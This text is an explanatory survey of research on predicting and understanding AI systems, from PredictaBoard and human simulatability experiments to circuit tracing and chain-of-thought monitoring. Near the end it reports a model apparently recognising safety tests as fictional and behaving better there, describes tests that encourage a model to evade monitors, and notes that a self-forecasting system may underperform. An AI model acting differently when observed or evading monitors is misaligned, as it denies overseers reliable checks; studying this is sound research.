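Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025), in *PredictaBoard*, make the same point with two self-driving cars. One always detects pedestrians by day but often fails at night, while the other fails less often overall but at random. They consider the first car safer because a human can take over at night. This is right if the human does take over, but if nobody acts on the prediction, the car that fails less often is safer.

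An average success rate hides this difference. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) mention in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* that the language model DeepSeek-R1 scores 79.8 per cent on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Nobody can estimate the model's chance of solving a particular problem from that figure alone, even if they know the problem is very easy or very hard.

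Whether an agent seems to fail at random also depends on the predictor. To an employee who sees the messages but not the addresses, the patchy agent may look as erratic as the other one. Somebody may also discover that the erratic agent's failures follow a pattern, such as occurring whenever a customer asks two questions at once. Researchers call uncertainty "epistemic" if better knowledge could remove it and "aleatoric" if it would remain. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that seemingly aleatoric uncertainty may turn out to be epistemic once someone finds the pattern.

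An agent that always fails also has an unpredictability of 0, because a predictor can forecast failure every time. Developers who cared only about predictability could therefore achieve it by building a useless system. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* recommends balancing predictability against success, and looking for a system's "validity envelope", the largest range of conditions in which it succeeds often enough and people can predict its success well enough. For the patchy agent, this is domestic orders. An agent that isn't robust can still be useful if the shop uses it only within its envelope.

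### Determinism, repetition and self-confidence

A deterministic system always gives the same output for the same input under the same conditions. A predictor with unlimited computing power could run a copy of such a system and check the result, so the system's unpredictability would be 0. For a predictor with realistic computing power, the unpredictability may be much higher. The halving-and-tripling rule, for example, involves no chance, but hardly anyone could guess how many steps a new number will take to reach 1.

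Conversely, a system that behaves randomly can be predictable in aggregate. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* considers a biased coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time. Even the best forecast for a single toss has an average penalty of 0.21, and more computing cannot lower it. But 1,000 tosses will almost always give between 650 and 750 heads. Similarly, the erratic agent will settle about 800 of the next 1,000 requests. That helps a manager decide how many people to hire to handle complaints, but it doesn't tell a customer whether the agent will settle her request about a kettle.

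Predictability is also different from repeating the same answer. An agent that always gives the same answer to a given message may be wrong every time, and the staff can't infer from that answer how it will respond to a message they haven't tried. The staff can also predict an agent's decision when its wording varies, for example if it always grants the refund.

Removing randomness from a model's answers did not reliably make its success easier to predict in a test by Lugoloobi and colleagues. They compared predictions for single answers, produced without any random choice of words, with predictions for the majority of five randomly varied answers. If chance were the main obstacle to prediction, the single answers should have been easier to predict. They were for one small mathematics model, with an AUROC of 0.84 against 0.76. But the scores were almost equal for a larger version, and the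 majority answers were easier to predict for a small general model, at 0.85 against 0.68. The comparison isn't perfect, because taking a majority also evens out some of the chance.

A system is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds. A calibrated system can still be unpredictable. The erratic agent would be perfectly calibrated if it attached "80 per cent sure" to every reply, but the shop still wouldn't know which replies to check.

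Language models are often not even calibrated. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models from three families to estimate their chances of success on 1,140 programming tasks before attempting them. Every model overestimated its success rate. Overconfidence seemed to decrease in newer Claude models, but not in newer Llama or GPT models.

A model's reports about itself can be badly calibrated and still be useful to a separate predictor. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) reports that models' ratings of their own skill at a task were a comparatively unreliable guide to their performance. Their probabilities for individual cases were also poorly calibrated, but on many tasks the models were more accurate when they gave more extreme probabilities, so a user could set aside answers with probabilities near the middle.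 According to *Beyond Confidence* (2026), most models' ratings of the effort a task required, or of their ability to do it, predicted failure better than their stated confidence did.

A separate predictor can also reject a task before the model runs, which saves the cost of running it. The model's own confidence is available only after it has run. One experiment in *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* compared the two approaches on four versions of GPT-3 that were reformatting data. The models' own confidence gave slightly better forecasts. For the largest version, its average penalty was 0.096, against 0.125 for the separate predictor. But rejecting every task with a predicted chance of success below 1 per cent avoided 46 per cent of the failures and lost only 1.5 per cent of the correct answers.

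The paper also warns of a conflict of goals if developers train a system to forecast its own success, because the system may do its main task worse in order to forecast better. In the extreme case it could fail every time and say so. (A user's own feeling that she can predict a system is no proof that she can, either.)

### Scoring a model together with its predictor

The PredictaBoard benchmark scores pairs of a language model and an "assessor" that predicts the model's errors. The model answers a large set of questions. The assessor learns from some of the results and then estimates, for each new question, the probability that the model will answer correctly. The assessor may use the model's activations from reading the question but not the model's answer, partly because a model may have learned to write wrong answers that sound convincing.

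The benchmark then rejects all questions for which the estimate falls below some threshold. As the threshold rises, the assessor rejects more questions, and if it is any good, the model gets more of the remaining ones right. Pacchiardi and colleagues plot this as an accuracy-rejection curve. They also report the "predictably valid region", which is the largest share of questions that the assessor can accept while keeping the model's errors within a chosen tolerance. With the best possible predictor, the shop's agents would score as follows:

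| Agent | Success rate | Average penalty | Region at 10% tolerance | Region at 20% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patchy | 80% | 0 | 80% | 100% |
| Erratic | 80% | 0.16 | 0% | 100% |
| Always fails | 0% | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The region gives the useless agent no credit for being predictable. Another flaw of the average penalty is that it depends heavily on the success rate. An agent that failed at random on one request in a hundred would have a penalty of only 0.0099, about a sixteenth of the erratic agent's, although nobody could predict its individual failures any better. PredictaBoard therefore also uses Winkler's score, which gives 0 to an assessor that always forecasts the model's average success rate and 1 to a perfect assessor.

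Pacchiardi and colleagues tested 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test on many subjects. They paired each model with 12 simple assessors that saw only the text of the questions, which made 492 pairs. Most assessors did about as well as guessing, and only a few came close to an AUROC of 0.7 or a Winkler's score of 0.15. The best model, a 2024 version of GPT-4o, answered about 75 per cent of the questions correctly. The best pairs had large valid regions at a tolerance of 20 per cent, but these were much smaller at 10 per cent and almost disappeared below 5 per cent. The results were even worse when the same assessors were applied to a different collection of questions.

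Pacchiardi and colleagues also looked at the biggest surprises from one of the best pairs. The questions that the model unexpectedly got wrong were short, and many seemed straightforward. Those it unexpectedly got right were very long, and many concerned law or engineering. They attribute these surprises to the model on the grounds that the assessor's estimates were reasonable. They may be right, but the assessor may also have relied too much on length, and a better one might have used other cues. The results show how well 12 simple assessors did, so they give only an upper limit on how unpredictable the models were.

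The choice of questions matters as well. Zhou and colleagues had a language model rate 16,108 questions on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of social science each question demands, and on how hard the answer is to guess. A predictor that used only these ratings achieved an average AUROC of 0.84 across 15 models. This looks like a great improvement over PredictaBoard, but on the same questions even a predictor that used a crude numerical summary of the words scored about 0.80. The collection covered 63 different tasks, so part of the improvement probably came from a mixture in which hard questions were easier to spot. (The ratings helped more on unfamiliar tasks.)

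Microsoft's article *ADeLe* gives this method's accuracy as about 88 per cent for models such as GPT-4o. In the 2025 version of the paper, 0.88 is the AUROC for GPT-4o, which is not a percentage of correct predictions, so the article's figure may be an AUROC misreported as accuracy.

### Predictability and judgement

Some philosophers doubt that we should want predictability from a system that has to use judgement. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, argues that narrow predictability is desirable in simple AI but becomes a problem in moral decisions, which often involve conflicting values and require a system to adapt. Suppose a customer misses the shop's refund deadline by two days because she was at her husband's funeral. An agent that refuses every late request is easy to predict, but a good employee would make an exception.

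Brophy adds that strict predictability is technically unrealistic because language models work with probabilities. This part of the objection is weaker, since developers can switch off the random choice of words. The remaining difficulty comes from the model's complexity and the predictor's limits.

Brophy proposes "broad predictability" instead of strict predictability. The system need not always give the same judgement, but its judgements should stay within the range that people could defend ethically. This fits the approach of *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* well, since "the decision is defensible" can serve as the validity indicator without specifying the decision. As with Deep Blue, the quality of the agent's results would be predictable even if its individual choices were not. I think this answers most of the objection, but two difficulties remain.

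The rules of chess settle exactly what counts as winning, whereas people disagree about which decisions are defensible. Brophy suggests using panels of experts and comparing the system's judgements with those of many different people, but admits that the measurement tools are still immature. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare the makers of a general AI to an engineer who has no idea how his aeroplane will fly, or even whether it will flap its wings, but assures everyone that it is very safe. They doubt that anyone could give any other kind of guarantee for a system that solves unforeseen problems in many fields. To make such a guarantee more than a hope, they say, one would have to verify what the system is trying to do, because nobody can check its behaviour in every situation beforehand.

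The other difficulty is that broad predictability can leave the people affected by a decision unsure what it will be. If granting and refusing the late refund are both defensible, the shop can trust its agent not to do anything outrageous, but the widow still doesn't know whether she will get her money. The shop could have its agent follow precedent, as courts do. The agent could make exceptions but would then have to treat similar cases the same way, so the next bereaved customer could expect what the first one received.

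## Does seeing the whole model help people predict it?

A model is simulatable if a person could work through it in reasonable time. This definition leaves open whether people shown a small model do work through it, and whether they then use its output better. Several research groups have run experiments to find out.

*Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019) reports how often people correctly worked out the output of three kinds of model. They succeeded in 717 of 930 attempts with decision trees (77 per cent), 592 with logistic regression (64 per cent) and 556 with neural networks (60 per cent). On a "what if" task, which asked for the output after the input was changed, they succeeded 77, 62 and 54 per cent of the time. The trees' lead is far too large to be due to chance, but chance may well explain the small gap between logistic regression and neural networks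 on the first task. That small gap fits Lipton's view that a compact neural network need not be harder to follow than a linear model.

The study measures effort by counting the operations a person needs for a given input. With a tree, the count depends on which path the input takes, while with the other two kinds of model it is the same for every input. The trees may therefore have done well partly because people could skip most of each tree. If so, the result is weak evidence about whether anyone could take in a whole tree. In separate experiments with sets of if-then rules, Lage and colleagues found that a model's size and the number of new concepts in it both affected how well people could simulate it.

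### The price of an apartment

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested what people gain from seeing a model's workings. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people, whom they recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. The experiments were pre-registered, meaning that the researchers recorded their hypotheses before they collected any data. Participants estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York City with the help of a model. The simpler version of this model was a formula much like the loan formula:

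price = 350,000 × (bathrooms) + 1,000 × (area in square feet) − 260,000

A longer version had six more inputs, such as the maintenance fee and the distance from the subway. The researchers randomly assigned people to the short or the long version, and either showed them the formula or presented the model as a "black box" that gave only a price. A fifth group had no model. For almost all the apartments, the two versions gave the same price after rounding to the nearest $100,000. Any difference between the four groups with a model therefore came from chance or from how the researchers presented the model.

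In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then went through twelve new ones. Those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the selling price. The average errors for the ten ordinary apartments among the twelve were:

| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's prediction | Distance of own estimate from the model's | Distance of own estimate from the real price |
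|---|---|---|---|
| Formula with 2 inputs | $132,000 | $155,000 | $233,000 |
| Formula with 8 inputs | $261,000 | $164,000 | $248,000 |
| Black box with 2 inputs | $206,000 | $144,000 | $232,000 |
| Black box with 8 inputs | $239,000 | $151,000 | $234,000 |
| No model | – | – | $331,000 |

As the researchers had expected, people who saw the two-input formula, which has three parameters, were much better than the others at guessing what the model would predict. But people who saw the eight-input formula did worse than everyone else, including those who saw no formula. The researchers had not planned this last comparison, but they found the same result in their second experiment. The eight-input formula has only nine parameters, and anybody with a pencil could work through it in a few minutes.

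Even with the two-input formula, most people apparently made a rough guess instead of calculating. For an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet, the formula gives 350,000 + 925,000 − 260,000 = $1,015,000, which most adults could work out exactly. The average error was $132,000, or about 11 per cent of the model's average prediction, and rounding explains at most $50,000 of that. People received $2.50 whatever they answered, so they had little reason to do the sums. Lipton's test concerns what a person can do with some effort, but people who could pass it may not make that effort.

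Seeing the formula did affect people's estimates. In a trial run for a later experiment, people made their own estimates before seeing the model's prediction, and those who had seen the two-input formula came closer to that prediction. The researchers suspect that these people had learned the value of a bathroom and a square foot from earlier examples.

Seeing the formula did not make people follow good advice more closely. On ordinary apartments, participants would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the model's price instead of adjusting it. People with the two-input formula gave final prices about as far from the model's as people with the eight-input black box did. Having a model reduced the average error by about $94,000, and how the model was presented made little difference. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices scaled down to match typical American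 ones, had almost the same results.

The third experiment, with 1,000 people, used a more direct measure of how far people take advice. Suppose someone first guesses $800,000, then sees that the model predicts $1,200,000, and settles on $1,000,000. She has moved halfway to the model's prediction, so her "weight of advice" is 0.5. Again, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found no significant difference between the simple, visible model and the complex, hidden one. Labelling the hidden model "Human Expert" also made no significant difference.

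### Mistakes in plain view

The researchers also tested whether people catch a model's mistakes more easily when they can see how it works. They put two odd apartments at the end of the series. One was invented and had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so it gives 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = $1,516,000, which is far too much for an apartment like this.

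People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. The gap, estimated from the published statistics, was about a fifth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers vary) in the first experiment and about a third in the second. These effects are modest, but they are the opposite of what the researchers expected.

The other odd apartment was a real one with one bedroom and two bathrooms. It sold for $649,000, but the two-input model's prediction was $1,190,000. In both experiments, people without a model estimated the price more accurately than people with one, and people with a model did worse if they could see its workings. But seeing the workings made no significant difference to how far people's estimates were from the model's prediction, so the evidence from this apartment is less clear.

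Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people had information overload, and that those busy with the formula overlooked the strange layout. They also considered anchoring, people's tendency to stay close to a number they have just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their final estimate while looking at their own guess of the model's prediction. Those with the simple formula had guessed that prediction well, and because it was too high, the price they were looking at was too high as well.

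The later experiments help separate these explanations. In the third, people priced all the apartments themselves before they learned that there was a model, and the harm from seeing the formula disappeared. The fourth, with 800 people and only the two-input model, removed that anchor by no longer asking people to guess the model's prediction, but seeing the formula still made them worse at correcting the price. Half of the participants also saw a red message about the apartment's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among them, people with and without the formula no longer differed significantly.

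This supports the view that people failed to notice the layout, although "overload" seems too strong a word for the effect of three numbers, and "distraction" would also explain the results. Another possibility is that people noticed the bathrooms but accepted the price because they could see how it was calculated. The message was a request to take the layout into account, so it could have corrected either mistake. But seeing the formula did not make people follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, as it presumably would have if seeing the calculation made the price more persuasive.

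A bank employee could make the same kind of mistake. The score of 166 came from a clerk's typing error, but the sum behind it is correct, so checking the sum won't reveal the error. To catch it, she has to look at the applicant's details and notice that 72 years is an implausible age for anyone's accounts.

Still, seeing the formula was very useful to the researchers, who noticed that it overvalued extra bathrooms and designed the odd apartments around that flaw. They point out that this would have been much harder with a black box. Searching a whole model for weak spots is a different job from using it to judge cases, and the experiments give no reason to hide a model from an auditor. For users, the researchers suggest warning about unusual cases, asking people for their own estimate first, and showing the model's workings only on request.

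### The feeling of being able to predict

People may feel that they can predict a system when they can't. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed a questionnaire to measure "perceived predictability", a user's sense that she can tell what a system will do. They compare it to the feeling of learning, citing a study in which students who took an active part in class learned more than students at a lecture but felt that they had learned less.

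Earlier work had already given reasons to doubt what people report about explanations. According to Schuff and colleagues, Hase and Bansal (2020) asked people whether an explanation showed why a system had reached its answer, and these ratings did not predict how well the same people could forecast the system's output. But someone can like an explanation without claiming to be able to predict anything, so the ratings may measure something else. The questions in the new questionnaire are more directly about prediction.

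It covers three facets of the feeling. Epistemic predictability is the feeling of having seen enough of the system to know what it will do. Aleatory predictability is the feeling that the system behaves consistently rather than by chance. Effective predictability is the overall feeling of being able to tell what it will do. Two employees at the shop may both feel unable to predict the refund agent, but for different reasons. A new employee may believe that the agent follows a firm rule but have seen too few refunds to know what the rule is. An employee who has watched thousands may have concluded that the agent partly decides at random.

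Schuff and colleagues first asked 20 crowdworkers what it means to understand an AI system, and most mentioned predictability unprompted. Another 20 described what it is like to feel able to predict one. Some of them did not want complete predictability, and one wrote that a system should be "just unpredictable enough". The researchers drew on the interviews and their own theory to write 60 statements. Six experts judged how relevant and clear these were, and 40 remained after revisions. Then 25 crowdworkers tried out the statements, most of them by paraphrasing each one and explaining their answers, and the researchers used the results to cut the list to 12.

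In the trials, some people said they felt neutral about a statement but chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 is neutral. The researchers therefore gave every point on the scale a verbal label.

The final version has two statements for each facet, such as "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior" for the aleatory one. The score is the average of the six answers. For example, someone might answer 4 and 5 on the effective statements, 3 and 3 on the epistemic ones, and 6 and 5 on the aleatory ones. Her score would be 4.3. She thinks that the system is consistent but that she hasn't seen enough of it.

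The researchers chose and checked the final six statements by showing 200 people an imaginary program that sorted coloured shapes into classes A and B. The program came in five versions, which differed in how many examples people saw and how consistently it classified the same shape. Participants predicted the class of three shapes and then rated the statements. The most predictable version scored about two points higher than the most random one, and scores differed significantly in six of the ten possible pairs of versions. The questionnaire can therefore detect large differences in predictability, at least with abstract shapes.

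The evidence for three separate facets is much weaker. Scores on the facets correlated at about 0.9, where 1 would mean they rose and fell exactly together, and Schuff and colleagues accept that one overall score fits the data well. Some of the wording may also blur the facets. One of the aleatory statements, "I can tell the reasons for the system's decisions", seems to concern understanding more than chance, since a person can know why a die landed on four and still be unable to predict the next throw.

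### Predicting a program that misreads reviews

In the second study, another 200 people predicted the outputs of a working program that classifies short restaurant reviews as positive or negative. The program looks up each word's score in a list, adds up the scores, and classifies the review as positive if the total is above zero. It doesn't handle negation properly, so it classifies "Not bad!" as negative. It also treats "don't" differently from "do not", so it classifies "I do not like it!" as negative but "I don't like it!" as positive.

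The researchers divided the participants into eight groups of 25. Six groups saw the ordinary program. Two of these saw no explanation, two saw a heatmap that coloured the important words, and two saw the same information as a bar chart. One group in each pair could also type in their own sentences. The other two groups saw no explanation and had versions of the program that added moderate or strong random noise to the word scores.

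All participants first studied 20 examples, half of which the program had got wrong, and then predicted its answers to new sentences. Someone who had noticed the quirk about contractions could work out that the program would call "Wouldn't recommend" positive, while anyone going only by the sentence's meaning would expect it to answer negative.

In the statistical analysis, moderate random noise made people's predictions about 15 percentage points worse, and strong noise made them about 17 points worse. Some loss was unavoidable because random noise can't be predicted. But people with the noisy programs did not feel significantly less able to predict them, even though the examples included two repeated sentences meant to reveal any inconsistency.

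Schuff and colleagues suspect an "illusion of explanatory depth", in which people think they understand something better than they do. People have their own opinions about whether a restaurant review is positive, and may mistake them for knowledge of the program. They had no such opinions about coloured shapes, and there their ratings did respond to randomness. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it directly.

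The form of the explanation had the opposite pattern of effects. People who saw heatmaps felt more able to predict the program than people who saw bar charts, by roughly 0.3 points on the seven-point scale, although both showed the same information. The study doesn't show whether heatmaps raised the feeling or bar charts lowered it. The difference largely disappeared among people who had typed in their own sentences.

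Neither kind of explanation significantly improved predictions, but this doesn't show that explanations are useless. The best estimates were gains of about 5 percentage points for heatmaps and 4 for bar charts, with a margin of error that includes both no gain and a gain twice as large. The displays also left out whether a word counted for or against the restaurant, showing only how much it mattered. And they explained single decisions, so the study did not test what happens when people can see the whole rule.

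The feeling of predictability was also almost unrelated to success, with a correlation of 0.05 between the questionnaire score and correct predictions. When the researchers took trust and other factors into account, people with higher scores did predict somewhat better. They conclude that the feeling predicts correctness but correctness does not predict the feeling. I wouldn't make much of this asymmetry, since one result passed the usual threshold for statistical significance and the other missed it.

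In the same analysis, people who trusted the program more, according to a separate questionnaire, predicted it less well. The choice of test sentences may explain much of this. The ordinary program was wrong about half of them, so anyone who trusted it to be right would have predicted about half of its answers incorrectly. With a program that was usually right, trust might well go with better predictions. People who saw heatmaps felt more able to predict the program than people who saw bar charts, but trusted it less, perhaps because the coloured words showed them how crude the program was.

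### Experts and large models

The researchers assigned people to groups at random, so the experiments can show what caused the differences between the groups. The apartment experiments are therefore enough to refute the claim that people always use a model better when they can see inside it. They can't show how large the effect would be for other people or other models. The participants were crowdworkers doing short tasks, usually in a field where they had no special knowledge.

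An estate agent probably wouldn't need a red warning to notice that a tiny apartment has three bathrooms. She could also compare the value the formula gives a bathroom with her own experience, and might reject the model altogether. But expertise does not guarantee careful use. Kaur and colleagues found that data scientists trusted two interpretability tools too much and misused them.

Nobody could repeat the apartment experiment with a large language model, because no participant could read the whole model. Researchers could show only partial explanations, which might be false. If people then failed to predict the model, it would be hard to tell whether they had misunderstood the explanation or the explanation was wrong. Partly for this reason, Schuff and colleagues chose a program that adds up word scores, so that the importance displayed for each word was its real importance in the calculation.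 They recommend that future studies of language models compare several methods of explanation, or check separately how faithful the explanations are.

Like the noisy review program, the shop's agent gives replies that depend partly on chance and has users with their own opinions about the right reply. The shop could also give the questionnaire to the ten employees who forecast the agent's refund decisions. If an update then made the agent more erratic, their forecasts would get worse, but they might still feel that they knew what it would do.

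## Can a model too large to survey be understood in parts?

A model like Mistral Large 4 is too large for anyone to work through, so people who want to know how it reaches its answers have to settle for a partial understanding. Mechanistic interpretability aims to explain the network piece by piece. Another option is to read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Either would help the shop if it let the staff predict something about their agent that they couldn't have learned by watching it.

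### Features, circuits and interventions

Most neurons (the small calculating units in a neural network) respond to many unrelated things, which makes it hard to understand a model by finding out what each neuron does. A likely reason for these mixed responses is "superposition", in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

Researchers therefore look for better units. A feature is a pattern of activity that matches a recognisable concept, such as Texas. A circuit is a group of features or neurons, together with the connections through which they produce a particular behaviour. To test a proposed circuit, researchers suppress or change part of the network while it runs and check whether the output changes as the proposed circuit implies.

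In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models to be easier to understand. They trained the models on Python code and forced most of the parameters to be zero, leaving only about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. They then set 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two continuations, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each one. They removed neurons by freezing them at their average values, so that they no longer responded to the input. The circuits were about a sixteenth of the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

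In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has nine connections. One neuron detects the opening quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. A later component uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the place where the model must choose. The model still did the task almost perfectly when everything outside the circuit was frozen, but did very badly when only the circuit was frozen.

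Another circuit let the researchers predict the model's mistakes. A Python list is enclosed in square brackets, so a list that ends with another list inside it needs two closing brackets. To choose between one and two, the model averages its signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and compares the result with a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15 (the numbers here are invented). After ten tokens, a simple list with one opening bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so the model closes both correctly. After 40 tokens, the nested list averages only 0.05, which is below the threshold, so we would expect the model to close it with one bracket by mistake.

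The real model did fail on long nested lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. It also closed a simple list with two brackets when a comment before it contained unmatched opening brackets. Its good results on short lists gave no reason to expect either mistake.

People want this kind of prediction from an explanation, but Gao and colleagues needed about a day of a researcher's time for each of three circuits, which they had chosen because they looked simple. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of the same ability, so the researchers do not expect them to match the best models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero parameters in sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models. This comes close to Lipton's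 decomposability, but a shop would not use such a model.

### Tracing one answer through a commercial model

Anthropic's researchers started from existing models instead. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues trained a "replacement model" that uses features to imitate much of the original model's calculation. Typically, at most a few hundred features are active for each token. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, has 30 million features.

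To explain an answer, the researchers record which features are active on that prompt and calculate how strongly each one affects the others and the output. Where the replacement model differs from the original, they add a correction, which nobody can interpret. They then prune the resulting graph, which typically removes nine-tenths of its nodes and loses a fifth of the behaviour it explained. They test what remains by intervening on the original model.

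Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". Their graph of the model's computation showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. If this is right, replacing Texas with another state should change the city. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The graph also showed a direct route from Dallas to Austin, which operated alongside the two-step route.

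The method's coverage is limited at every stage:

- Without corrections, the replacement for a smaller test model chose the same next token as the original in about 50 per cent of cases. (The researchers had left out the easiest tokens.)
- In a representative graph, features rather than corrections supplied about 80 per cent of the input to the important nodes. On a stricter score, which rewards complete explanations, the figure was 61 per cent.
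- Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms.

The corrections make the replacement model's output exactly match the original's on the prompt under study, but the replacement may still compute that output differently. When Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in both models, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged in later layers. The method also shows what information the model moved from one word to another, but not why.

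Such a graph might show the shop's staff that an attached photograph pushed the agent towards granting a particular refund. They could then predict that the agent would refuse the same request without the photograph, and test this by resending the request without it. But the graph would explain only the agent's response to that one message, and the agent might process the next one differently.

A newer technique covers more prompts but gives less detail. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) looked for what a model is ready to say, whether or not it says it. For each token in the vocabulary, they calculated how a small change in activations affects the model's tendency to produce that token now or later, and averaged the results over a thousand prompts. The resulting "J-lens" can be applied to a new prompt to give a ranked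 list of words for each point in the calculation.

When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, "soccer" appeared on the list just before the model named it. After they swapped the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "rugby". In a wider test, they split the model's representation of each item into the part the lens can read and the remainder. Swapping the readable part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for the remainder.

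Yet the readable part never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation in the activations, and usually consisted of about 25 word patterns at a time. Much of the remainder seems to be grammar and bookkeeping, so the hidden share of what matters may be smaller than 90 per cent. The model could still classify text and answer many factual multiple-choice questions with the readable part suppressed, but it failed at questions that needed several reasoning steps it didn't write out.

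The lens could warn a tester about results that won't carry over to real use. In some safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared on the list, although nothing the model wrote suggested that it had recognised a test. Suppressing the patterns behind these words sometimes brought out bad behaviour that the test had missed. But the lens can only identify concepts that have a single token, and its list doesn't show how the words relate to each other. If "photo" and "fake" appeared while the shop's agent was reading a complaint, the staff would not know whether the agent was about to reject the photograph or had considered whether it was fake and dismissed the idea.

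### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Researchers can be satisfied with an explanation of a model that leaves out something important. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing an explanation more strictly, by using it to prove how well the model performs. A good explanation should let researchers prove a strong guarantee with little calculation.

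They tried this on tiny models that take four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and name the largest. There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs. The simplest proof runs the model on all of them and counts the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92 per cent over 151 models, and requires no understanding of how the model works.

Each model uses a simple method, giving every number in the input a share of its attention and copying the numbers it attends to. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so 40 gets over a billion times as much as 23. But if the input contains one 40 and three 39s, the 40 gets only slightly more than half of the attention. The explanation therefore suggests that a model might go wrong when several numbers are nearly as large as the largest, or when all the numbers are very small, because the models copy very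 small numbers less reliably.

One shorter proof uses only the fact that the model adds up contributions from separate paths and averages over the numbers it attends to. For the input 5, 40, 12, 23, the proof keeps the last number in place because it has a special role in the calculation. It then checks inputs that contain 40, 23 and copies of either 5 or 12, but not both. If the model gets all of these right, it must also get the original right, roughly because a mixture of 5 and 12 can't distort the average more than the worse of the two does alone. The proof now considers at most 64^3 = 262,144 combinations of a largest number, a last number and one other.

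A still shorter proof also uses the fact that the model gives larger numbers more attention. It groups all numbers well below the largest and assumes that the model receives whichever of them would mislead it most. If the model would still answer correctly, the proof counts all the cases as correct. Otherwise it counts them all as wrong, although the model may get most of them right.

| Proof | Calculations | Values left unexplained | Guaranteed accuracy |
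|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 141 trillion | about 1.1 billion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | about 34 million | about 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Group the small numbers as well | about 2 million | about 8,000 | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder estimates | about 2 million | about 8,000 | 34.9% |

The third column shows how much each proof leaves unexplained, which the researchers measure as the number of values someone would still need to describe the model's behaviour fully. Trying every input leaves 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs, or about 1.1 billion values. Understanding the model's structure reduces this to thousands.

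The table also shows that the shorter proofs gave weaker guarantees. This is because the explanation was slightly false: it treats attention as depending only on the size of each number, but other things have a small effect in the trained models, and a proof has to assume the worst case for anything the explanation omits. Among proofs of similar length, guarantees tended to be tighter for models that fitted the explanation better, so a guarantee can be used to grade an explanation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) recommends the method for this purpose because it rewards both accuracy and simplicity, and cites two later papers on the method, by Wu and colleagues and by Jaburi and colleagues.

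Assuming the worst is also the main obstacle to using such proofs on larger models. Suppose a hundred parts of a model each have an unexplained error of one point, upwards or downwards independently and at random. The errors will mostly cancel, and the total will typically be about 10 points. Unless a proof accounts for this cancellation, it has to allow for 100. In a network with many layers, later calculations can also magnify the errors. Even in the tiny models, simplifying each component of the attention calculation separately made the error allowance so large that the guarantee became useless.

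Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel. They suggest that researchers may have to give up worst-case proofs and make arguments about typical cases instead. A shop that wanted a proof about its agent would also need an exact definition of a correct refund. That is harder to write than a definition of "the largest of four numbers", because "a reasonable exception for a bereaved customer" is open to interpretation.

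### Reading what the model writes

Many language models write out intermediate steps, which researchers call a chain of thought, before they answer. The steps are in ordinary language, so a person can read them without special tools. When there is too much text for people to read, a second program can read it.

Monitorability is how well a monitor can detect a model's misbehaviour. The system card for OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, describes it as how much incriminating information the chain of thought contains. To measure it, OpenAI asks what information a monitor needs to catch the model in various scenarios. In some tests the researchers leave the model's signals unaltered, and in others they encourage the model to evade detection.

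Any such score depends on the monitor as well as the model. Suppose the shop's agent pays 1,000 refunds, 20 of them improper, and a monitor flags 15 of the improper ones and 30 others. It catches 75 per cent of the improper refunds, but only a third of its flags are correct. A monitor that flags half of all refunds might catch all 20, but the agent's reasoning would be no more revealing than before.

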